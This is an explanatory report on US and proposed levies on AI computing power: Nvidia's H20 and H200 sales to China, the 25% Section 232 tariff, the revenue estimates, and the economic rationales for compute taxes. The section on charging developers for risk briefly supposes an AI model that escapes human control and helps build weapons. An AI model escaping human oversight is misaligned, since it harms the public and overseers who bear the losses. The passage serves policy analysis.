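# Licensing fees and revenue levies on sales of AI computing power

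## How AI chips are sold and how a government can charge for them

A levy on AI computing power is a compulsory payment to a government on the sale or use of AI hardware, or for permission to sell it. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do the calculations that train AI models and run them for users. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors that companies such as Nvidia and AMD design for this work and that are installed by the thousand in data centers. Governments can tax chip sales, take a share of sellers' revenue, charge for licenses, or tax the data centers and services that use the chips. The United States has made the main attempt so far. In August 2025 the US government demanded 15% of the revenue from certain Nvidia and AMD chips sold to China, and since January 2026 it has imposed a 25% import tariff on a more powerful class of chips that pass through the United States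 on their way to China.

### From design to data center

Nvidia designs its chips and writes much of the software that runs on them, but hires other companies to make them. According to Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea produce the silicon wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory; and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) do assembly and testing. AMD works in much the same way.

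Memory and packaging are important steps in making an AI chip. Large models need processors that exchange data with memory very fast, so manufacturers stack several layers of memory and set them right beside the processor, inside one package. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), packaging now determines how much data a chip can move, how much power it draws and how many usable units come off the production line. The resulting chips are expensive, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that chips are the most costly item in an AI data center.

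Taiwan's government is best placed to tax a chip while it is still in a Taiwanese factory. At this stage, the US government can tax the designer's profit, and it already does. In the three months to April 2026, Nvidia booked about $11.6 billion of income tax across all governments on $69.9 billion of pre-tax income.

The government can next collect money at the border, by charging a tariff when a finished server bound for Virginia passes through US customs. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia does not pass through US customs, so the United States can charge for it only through its export rules or by requiring it to pass through American territory first. The 25% charge relies on this detour.

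Three direct customers accounted for 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026. Some direct customers are cloud companies that will use the chips themselves, while others are server makers and distributors that resell them. A tax on sales to direct customers would involve very few taxpayers, but the government would learn little about where the chips end up. Nvidia reports revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and warns that the goods may ship elsewhere.

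A handful of companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The laboratories that build the most capable models mostly rent their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A government could therefore tax the rental of computing time as well as the sale of chips. It could also tax what the laboratories charge their own customers, often by the token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes), or tax the data center itself through its property or electricity.

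Some AI chips are never sold, because Google and Amazon design their own and install them in their own data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its cost estimate for Google's chips on what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, because Google was the chips' only direct customer until it began selling to outsiders in 2026. A percentage tax on chip sales would therefore apply to the full price of an Nvidia chip, including Nvidia's profit, while a Google chip would be taxed on something closer to its cost, or not at all.

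### Why governments reach for compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons, unrelated to revenue, for regulators to monitor AI chips. Large clusters are easy to detect because they hold tens of thousands of chips and draw tens of megawatts. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and rate them by speed. Very few companies make them. The other ingredients of AI are much harder to track or measure, since anyone can easily copy a published algorithm and there is no good unit for talent. The same properties make chips easier to tax, because a tax collector also has to find what is being taxed, count it and identify who owes the money.

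Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how few companies there are at each step. The yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the market shares sᵢ:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration on a scale where ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud services score 1,410 and the use of leading AI models scores about 1,150. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms supply, scores 4,174, and advanced packaging, where TSMC has about 90% of the market, scores 8,100. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips themselves but reports that a single firm has a share of about 86%.

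The narrowest point in the supply chain may be a poor place for a levy, and arithmetic in the same paper helps to explain why. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. A 25% levy on a component that makes up 2% of a server's cost would therefore add 0.5% to the cost of the server, which brings in little money and changes hardly anyone's plans. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in tiny amounts and that comes almost entirely from China, is the extreme case. Control of it matters because a government can cut off the supply, but taxing it would be nearly worthless.

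The concentration may not last either. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Yoon and colleagues (2026) warn that any system of control built on it can work only for a limited time, because China is investing heavily in its own chipmaking.

Counting chips is also harder than it sounds. Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many units they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue, prices and press reports, and the top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom. A tax authority could demand the real numbers, but it would still have to choose a unit. Epoch converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the chip's top speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2023, and multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, so a levy based on speed would charge for 2.3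 million units, while a levy per chip would charge for one million.

### The size of the market

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it, 110% more than a year earlier. The breakdown in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of the company's filing, puts $60.1 billion of that with the large public clouds and consumer internet companies, and the other $47.5 billion with smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. (US securities regulators have opened an early-stage inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, according to press reports relayed in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*; it may end without charges.)

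If sales had stayed the same, a 1% levy on the data center figure would have raised about $1.1 billion in that quarter. The existing American charges apply to a far smaller amount of sales. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the following quarter includes no sales of data center compute to China.

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips, but other companies sell them too. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released by Epoch AI in January 2026, put the world's stock of AI chips at more than the equivalent of 15 million H100s. A few months later, Epoch AI put capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and found that most of this compute probably goes to something other than the leading laboratories' models. A chip tax aimed at frontier AI would therefore probably fall mostly on other users.

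Profits explain much of the interest in a levy. Nvidia kept $77.5 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, about two thirds, as operating income after paying for manufacturing, research and staff. Economists call income above what a seller needs to keep supplying a good economic rent, and in theory a government can tax it away without reducing supply. Nobody knows how much of Nvidia's profit is rent, since some of it rewards research that the company paid for years ago and that might have failed. It is also unclear who would bear the burden of a levy, which economists call its incidence. The company that pays the levy can try to raise its prices, but how much it can pass on depends on whether its customers can buy elsewhere. Nvidia told investors that it might not be able to pass on all, or any, of the 25% tariff.

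### The forms a charge can take

"Levy" covers any compulsory payment to a government, whatever its legal name. These are the forms that matter for AI chips, with invented figures for illustration:

| Form | What sets the amount | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User fee | The cost of a service that the government gives the payer | A seller pays $500 because inspecting its shipment costs the government $500 |
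| Sales or excise tax | A percentage of the price, or a fixed sum per item | A cloud company pays $1,000 on each AI chip it buys |
| Tariff | A percentage of value, or a fixed sum, on goods entering the country | An importer pays 25% on a $30,000 chip, or $7,500, at customs |
| Royalty | A share of the value or quantity of what the payer extracts or sells | A chip designer pays 5% of every sale, much as an oil company pays for oil from public land |
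| Auctioned license | The winning bid | Exporters bid for a limited number of permits, and the highest bidders get them |
| Negotiated revenue share | A bargain between the government and one company | A company agrees to hand over 15% of its sales and receives permission to sell |

Lawyers call a charge ad valorem when it is a percentage of value, as most tariffs are.

A seller could lose the same $7,500 under several of these names. In the United States, the name and the facts behind it help determine whether the government may take the money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the Supreme Court lets the government charge exporters a user fee that fairly matches the service they receive. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that a fee set as a percentage of the goods' value rarely matches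 the service in this way. A president can set a tariff only where Congress has delegated that power. Renaming a charge may not make it legal, because a court may ask whether an "import tariff" that seems to fall only on goods headed abroad is really a tax on exports.

### What an export license is

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given foreign buyer. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, issues the licenses for AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a list of "dual-use" goods and technologies, which have civilian uses as well as military or criminal ones. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on why the item is on the list and where it is going. For some destinations BIS officials presume they will refuse a license, and for others they weigh each case.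 The rules also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal amount of American content, so a chip that has never been in the United States can need a US license.

A license often has conditions attached. Nvidia lists time limits and requirements for how buyers install, maintain and use the chips. A license also does not guarantee a buyer, particularly when the buyer's own government objects, as China's has.

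Congress wrote the 2018 law for security, to restrict exports that could strengthen another country's military, and the same law barred fees in connection with license applications. Yet the idea of charging for licenses keeps coming up because a license that officials may refuse is worth a great deal to the company that gets it.

### Collecting money and spending it

A government agency may not spend the money raised from chip sales just because it collected it. Under the US Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only through an appropriation, a law by which Congress permits the spending. A chip tariff would therefore not, by itself, pay for more staff at BIS.

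Congress can tie a levy's revenue to a particular use. It can pass an earmark, a rule that reserves the proceeds for a stated purpose, or it can let an agency use the fees it collects, as the Food and Drug Administration does with the fees drug companies pay toward reviews of their medicines. Without such a law, the money goes into the Treasury's general fund. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the companies were to pay the 15% share of their China sales directly to the Treasury, so that money was apparently headed for the general fund. A promise that a chip levy will fund AI safety research therefore depends on two laws, one to impose the levy and one to direct the spending, and the second may be harder to pass.

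### What a designer has to decide

A government that wants to charge for AI computing power first has to decide whether the charge should raise money, which requires sales to continue, or slow the spread of chips, which succeeds when sales stop. That purpose guides the choice of levy base, the thing the government measures, which could be chips, licenses, hours of computing, tokens or data centers. The government then has to decide the rate and whether a statute, a formula or an auction should set it. The charge also needs a law that authorizes it and must be constitutional, and the government has to decide who may spend the proceeds and on what. It also has to guard against officials approving risky exports because approvals bring in revenue.

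When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, he named a rate of 25% for the government's charge but did not specify what the rate would apply to.

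## The American charge on Nvidia's sales to China, 2025 to 2026

The 25% tariff was the Trump administration's second attempt to take a share of Nvidia's sales to China. The first was a 15% share of revenue from a weaker chip, the H20, and Nvidia's top lawyer has since testified that the company never paid it. The tariff has probably raised hundreds of millions of dollars, but the government has published no account of the money.

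### The 15% share of H20 sales

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, out of concern that Chinese companies and the Chinese military would use them to build powerful AI. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20 and at first issued none, which amounted to a ban. It changed course that summer, and in August the White House said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales of the H20 and of AMD's comparable chip, the MI308. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had negotiated him down to 15%.

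Trump described the payment as the price of permission. In a letter of protest that September, three Democratic members of the House, Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025), quoted him as saying he had told the company to "pay us as a country something" because he was giving it a release. They called this a shake-down and asked him to reverse it. They wrote that licenses should depend on technical requirements that experts at BIS, the licensing office, apply impartially.

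Press reports at the time said that the two companies had agreed to the 15%, and many still do. Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, gave a different account under oath to the leaders of two House committees on December 2, 2026 (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript*, 2026). *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) quotes the main passages. Teter said that officials had expressed "an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay, and that he told them it would not, because no statute or regulation required it. He also cited the Export Control Reform Act's ban on license fees and the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which seemed to forbid such a payment. Nvidia shipped a small number of H20s, and he testified that "we didn't pay any 15 percent" on them.

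Teter has an interest in giving this account, since a payment without a legal basis would be awkward for Nvidia to explain. But Nvidia told investors much the same in a quarterly filing in August 2025, saying that officials expected to receive 15% or more of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it. Teter spoke only for Nvidia, so his testimony does not establish whether AMD paid anything on sales of the MI308.

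Little money was at stake. Nvidia's licensed H20 sales came to about $60 million by January 2026, partly because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. The government's share would have been:

0.15 × $60 million = $9 million

The charge would have been $12 million at the 20% that Trump first asked for. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 averaged about $9 million every ten minutes.

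### Haggling over the H200

The H200 is a much more powerful chip than the H20, and the charge for permission to sell it was higher. Huang described the negotiations to House members in a closed-door interview on December 1, 2026. Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026). Huang thought that was too high and proposed 15%, the rate the White House had announced for the H20. Trump then decided on 25%, and Huang accepted. He told the lawmakers that he would have liked a lower rate but that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift" to Nvidia. He estimated the market Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year.

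Teter remembered looser discussions, in which the president was "casting around" and asking what would happen to Nvidia's business if he added a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%. He said Huang's role was to explain the commercial consequences. The two accounts are compatible, and in both the rate came out of a conversation between the president and Huang, whose company would pay it.

Huang described the result as a regulation. "It is not a revenue share, and it's not an agreement," he said, as quoted in *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (Taylor, 2026). His description fits the charge in its later form, because any company that imports a covered chip owes the tariff, but not the charge as it began.

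Trump announced the policy on December 8, 2025, a few weeks after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and said that "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House then explained that the chips would go from the factories in Taiwan to the United States for a "security review". The government would collect the 25% as an import tariff when they arrived, and the chips would then go on to China.

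### How the license and the tariff fit together

The administration carried this out in January 2026 through a tariff proclamation and a BIS licensing rule. Trump signed the proclamation on January 14 under Section 232, a 1962 law that lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The proclamation justifies the tariff by America's dependence on foreign chips and does not mention sales to China. The licensing rule took effect on January 15 and does not mention the 25%. A company that wants to sell an H200 in China has to comply with both.

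Nvidia first applies for an export license. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume that they would refuse one for the H200. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now weigh each application on its merits if the chip falls below two limits. Its "total processing performance" must be under 21,000. This is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The chip must also exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes of data per second with its memory. The H200 scores about 15,800 and exchanges 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for data centers are too fast to qualify.

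The applicant must then certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. It must also certify that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States, and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers to prevent anyone excluded by the export rules from using the chips over the internet. The applicant must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and an independent laboratory must confirm before export that the chips perform as described.

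A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial interest in the deal, must test the chips on American soil. It only has to test a representative sample from each batch, but the whole batch must enter the country because only "exports from the United States" qualify for the new review. Officials still presume that they will refuse a license for chips shipped to China from anywhere else, including those sent straight from Taiwan after a sample has been tested in America. The batch becomes liable for the tariff when it enters the United States.

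The tariff covers very few products. The filing instructions for importers, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), define the taxed chips by two narrow ranges:

| Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
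| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The ranges seem tailored to these two chips, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) also gives as its examples. This tariff does not cover the H20, which scores below 2,400, or Blackwell chips, which are too fast. Huang told the House members that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% on Blackwell sales to China too, but the administration would first have to rewrite both documents.

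Most American buyers of the same chips do not pay the tariff. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for use in US data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, industry and the public sector. The commerce secretary can exempt other uses that strengthen the American supply chain. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the tariff would apply to any chip that stays in the country.

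The filing instructions define a US data center as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so only very large facilities qualify. An established company that imports H200s for a smaller site could therefore owe the 25% charge, unless another exemption covers it.

Clause 6 of the proclamation and the filing instructions both bar drawback, a refund of up to 99% of the duty that American importers can usually claim when they re-export goods. Without this ban, the tariff could have raised little money, because the H200s in this arrangement enter the United States only to be exported again. A company that had paid $600 million in duty could have reclaimed $594 million.

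Exporters may be able to avoid the tariff by using foreign trade zones, which are sites inside the United States that count as outside it for customs purposes. Goods shipped from a zone to another country are normally exempt from duty. The proclamation applies the tariff to covered chips in a zone when they enter the American market, but its clause on zones does not apply it to chips shipped directly abroad. It is not publicly known whether any exporter has tried this. BIS could still refuse a license to a company that did.

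Few outside observers think the chips' stop in America is mainly about security. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that it is "widely accepted" that the review exists to let the government collect its 25%. The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, concludes that the tariff appears to implement Trump's announcement about China. The timing also supports this view. On December 22, two weeks after Trump announced the rate, the commerce secretary sent him the report on which the tariff formally rests.

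### Many licenses, few deliveries

For months the new system produced no sales. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, testified on February 24, 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that no H200s had gone to China. Senator Chris Coons then wrote to ask for a clearer answer, according to his office's *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026). Nvidia's filings, as Taylor reads them, show no licensed sales through April and only a very small amount in the three months to July.

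BIS, meanwhile, was approving many licenses. License applications are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records for China, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that BIS gave these approvals within six months. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s.

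The largest buyers named in press accounts are Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

An approval sets an upper limit on shipments, which the rule's conditions may lower. Sales to China may not exceed half of American sales of the same product, so Nvidia could ship all 580,000 H200s only if it had shipped at least 1.16 million to customers in the United States.

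Beijing has set the tighter limit. Chinese companies are short of computing power and want the chips, but their government has restricted imports to make them less dependent on American technology. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s in recent months, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

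The American duty is due when the chips enter the United States, before they reach the Chinese border, so the importer bears the risk that China will turn them away. If that happens, the ban on drawback prevents the importer from reclaiming the duty on the grounds that the sale fell through. A careful seller would want China's import permit in hand before sending any chips to the American laboratory.

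Deliveries picked up in the autumn. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, all from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On November 17 Colette Kress, who was running the company during a short break in Huang's tenure, told investors that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China.

Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. China's import limits are an obvious possible reason. A day earlier, the Commerce Department had also issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). The rule concerns rented access to chips rather than licensed purchases, and no public evidence connects it to Nvidia's decision.

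### How much the tariff has raised

A first estimate takes the rate and multiplies it by Nvidia's sales:

0.25 × $2.4 billion = $600 million

There is also a figure from the government's side. Taylor, a former Homeland Security official who campaigns against Trump, reports that the customs agency's trade statistics list $955 million in tariffs assessed on this class of chips through early November. The number rests on his reading of that page, and he is hardly neutral, but it is a specific figure that the agency could easily correct. Dividing it by the tariff rate gives the value of the goods that importers declared:

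$955 million ÷ 0.25 = $3.82 billion

Importers therefore declared about $1.4 billion more than Nvidia reported in sales for the autumn quarter. Taylor estimates that Nvidia's disclosed sales account for between $600 million and $820 million of the duty, but does not say what accounts for the rest.

The two numbers would differ for ordinary reasons. An importer owes duty when the chips arrive, while Nvidia reports revenue when it completes a sale, so chips that were in the testing laboratory on October 25 would appear in the customs total but not in Nvidia's. The customs total also runs about two weeks longer and includes the small summer sales.

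Other importers may also account for some of the gap. AMD's MI325X is subject to the same tariff, and so are H200s for American sites that do not qualify for an exemption. If a server contains one of these chips, the importer pays 25% on the whole server, including the processors, memory and case.

The value that importers declare matters even more and could move the estimate in the other direction. Customs officers usually start from the price in the sale that brought the goods to the United States. If Nvidia itself imports chips that contractors made for it in Taiwan, that price may be closer to what Nvidia pays the contractors than to what Alibaba pays Nvidia. If a chip is declared at $8,000 and sells in China for $25,000, the 25% duty is $2,000, or 8% of the sale price. Trump announced a 25% share of chip sales, but a 25% tariff raises that much only if the declared value equals the price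 in China. Nvidia has not published the values it declares.

Assessed duties can still be changed or refunded. An importer deposits an estimated duty at entry, and customs officers settle the final amount later, typically after about ten months. The importer can contest that amount, and a court could order refunds if it found the tariff unlawful, which some lawyers think possible.

The reported stockpile in Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with either figure. The table compares the amounts, using an assumed price of $25,000 per H200 in the last two rows:

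| What is counted | Value | Duty at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter to October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion | $600 million |
| Imports implied by the customs figure | $3.8 billion | $955 million |
| All 580,000 H200s that BIS approved | $14.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | $15 billion | $3.75 billion |

At that price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion corresponds to about 96,000 chips. This roughly fits the report that several large companies had received 10,000 each, but not a warehouse holding 600,000, unless Nvidia had yet to count most of those as sold. If all 600,000 had passed through the United States valued at close to their sale price, the duty would have been about four times the amount in the customs statistics.

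The stockpile may be smaller than the two anonymous sources believed. Or the chips may have entered the United States at a low declared value. Spread over 600,000 chips, $3.82 billion is about $6,400 each, which might be near the cost of making one. Or some of the chips may have reached Hong Kong without passing through American customs. They would still have needed a license, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and 600,000 is slightly more than the number of H200s that BIS approved. Public records don't show which explanation is right. The customs agency could largely resolve the question by publishing how many chips it has taxed and their average value.

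The government has probably assessed somewhat less than $1 billion on this class of chips so far, most of it on chips for China. With Nvidia's shipments halted, the total is unlikely to grow much. The $3.6 billion in the table is roughly the duty that would have been due if every H200 BIS approved had been delivered and taxed at full price. Huang's figure of $100 billion a year for the lost Chinese market would imply $25 billion in annual duty, but most of that market is probably for chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell there.

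### Where the money went

The chip duties presumably went into the Treasury's general fund, as tariff revenue ordinarily does, but no official has confirmed it. Taylor could find no statement from the White House, the Commerce Department or the Treasury saying how much the government has collected, what valuation it used, or where the money is now. He writes that the line in the customs statistics is the only public record of the money.

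Taylor asks whether the president might have redirected the money from the chip duties. The precedent he has in mind is the administration's use of $300 million from a government settlement with TikTok to pay for Trump's building projects in Washington, which Vice President JD Vance confirmed in December 2026. No public evidence suggests that the chip duties were also redirected.

The senior Democrats on the Senate and House tax committees, who call the arrangement an unconstitutional tax on exports, opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia in November 2026, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. House members questioned Huang for nearly twelve hours in an interview whose transcript runs to 253 pages, but by Taylor's account, nobody asked him how much Nvidia had paid.

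## Deciding what the levy is for

The Trump administration has never settled on a reason for charging Nvidia, and the wider debate on taxing AI also lacks an agreed purpose. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the debate jumped to "which tax?" before anyone had settled what lawmakers want to achieve. Ramzanali (2026) lists options in *34 Ways to Tax AI* but doesn't recommend any in particular.

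Supporters of a levy on compute mostly want one of four things: to make developers pay for the risks they impose on others, to slow AI down, to give the public a share of unusually high profits, or to pay for oversight. A rate that suits one of these aims can defeat another.

### Charging developers for risk

The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out in 1920 that a factory owner pays for coal and labor but not for the smoke that the neighbors breathe, so he has too little reason to reduce it. Economists call this kind of cost to others an externality. A Pigouvian tax charges the owner the cost that each extra unit of the activity imposes on everyone else.

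Supporters see the same fault in AI development. A company that trains a more powerful model keeps the profits. If the model helps someone build a biological weapon, or escapes human control, most of the losses fall on people who never bought the product. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so even a careful board may accept a gamble that the public would refuse. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count future generations among the people who bear this risk without sharing in the gains.

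For a possible disaster, the tax on a training run would be:

tax = increase in the probability of the disaster × cost of the disaster

If a run raises the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 100,000, its developer owes $100 million, but if the increase is one in 10 million, the developer owes $1 million. Nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth, and Faivre and Cen call such estimates "inherently speculative". They find it easier to price the strain that data centers put on local power and water supplies, because utilities already meter both.

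A Pigouvian tax succeeds when developers take fewer risks that aren't worth taking, so they must be able to lower their bill by making their work safer. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions charging each company for the number of calculations it performs, but a developer would then pay more if it ran safety tests than if it skipped them. Faivre and Cen discuss lower rates for models that score well on safety benchmarks, but warn that companies might raise their scores without reducing the underlying risk much.

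### Buying time

Some supporters want the levy to slow AI development for a while, rather than to price it correctly. They argue that companies are racing to build systems that nobody yet knows how to control reliably, and that every year of delay gives safety researchers and lawmakers a chance to catch up. Others want to give workers time to adjust. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax is a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation".

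Some evidence suggests that more expensive computing power would slow AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computing power, so halving one would halve the other. But the model rules out the scenario that many supporters of a slowdown fear most, in which AI systems improve themselves through better software alone.

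An early proposal, written for a hackathon on slowing progress toward artificial general intelligence, would have taxed training data. Its formula also counts a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model learns in training:

tax = rate × parameters × bytes of training data − allowance

The proposal applies the formula to the model behind ChatGPT, which it describes as having 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. If the rate were set so that the tax on this model was $1 billion, with no allowance, the tax on a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so this "data tax" is close to a tax on training compute.

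The proposal would spend the money on AI safety research and social programs. It puts the $1 billion charge at 200 times the cost of the training run, which implies a run costing about $5 million. Few companies would pay such a charge. If none did, the tax would slow AI as intended but raise no money for safety research. A government could save the early proceeds in an endowment, but only if some companies paid first.

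### A share of the profits for the public

The case for taking economic rent (income above what keeps a seller in business) rests on the idea that the public helped create it. AI companies draw on publicly funded research and on text that millions of people wrote. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call a tax the best way to secure "the public's standing as a co-owner of AI". The argument is stronger for chips sold to China, because those sales need government permission and supporters can ask why Nvidia's shareholders should keep all the value of that permission.

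Because a tax on true rent leaves supply unchanged, the rate could in theory approach 100%. A charge on sales can reduce supply. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000. A 25% charge on the sale takes $7,500, or 37.5% of the profit. A second buyer can afford only $12,000. Without the charge, the seller would earn $2,000 from this buyer. With it, the seller would keep $9,000, which is less than the chip cost to make, and would refuse the sale. Under a 37.5% tax on profit, the seller would still earn $1,250 and would make the sale.

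Taxing profit is also difficult, because not all profit is rent. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a Brookings Institution working paper, say that a tax on cash flow, with an immediate deduction for all investment, could in theory isolate the rent. The government would then have to give relief for losses at the same rate as it taxes gains, and it would still have to distinguish rent from the return on a risky investment that succeeded.

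Other supporters want the money because they expect older taxes to fail. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, warn that governments live mainly off taxes on work, and that automation could shrink this income just as more people need support. They use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national income that taxes on labor can raise:

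maximum share = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% to 18% as capital's share rises from 40% to 80%. Irwin and colleagues add that AI companies, like other multinationals, can book their profits in low-tax countries. They would therefore tax AI where customers use it, with a surcharge on each sale of tokens.

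Mass unemployment from AI is still a forecast, and compute is a small base for replacing taxes on work. Korinek told the *Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money". At the latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's data center sales come to $430 billion a year worldwide. If the United States could collect 25% of that without reducing sales, it would raise $108 billion, roughly 2% of federal revenue.

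Irwin and colleagues also warn that if the levy succeeds, a government could come to rely on revenue from AI and have less reason to look after its citizens. Governments that rely on revenue from oil already have this problem, because they don't depend on taxing their citizens. The paper proposes passing the tax early, while citizens still have leverage. That might secure a good law, but it would not stop a later government from changing it.

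### Paying for oversight

The fourth purpose, funding the work of testing models, investigating incidents and enforcing the rules, needs far less money. Supporters think the companies that make this work necessary should pay for it. Otherwise taxpayers pay, or the work goes undone in years when Congress has other priorities. Faivre and Cen report that for 2026 Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at least $55 million for AI research, with up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that evaluates AI models. NIST asked for $73 million for 2027.

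For cost recovery, the rate is the budget divided by the sales that the government charges. With Nvidia's data center sales as the base:

$73 million ÷ $430 billion = 0.017%

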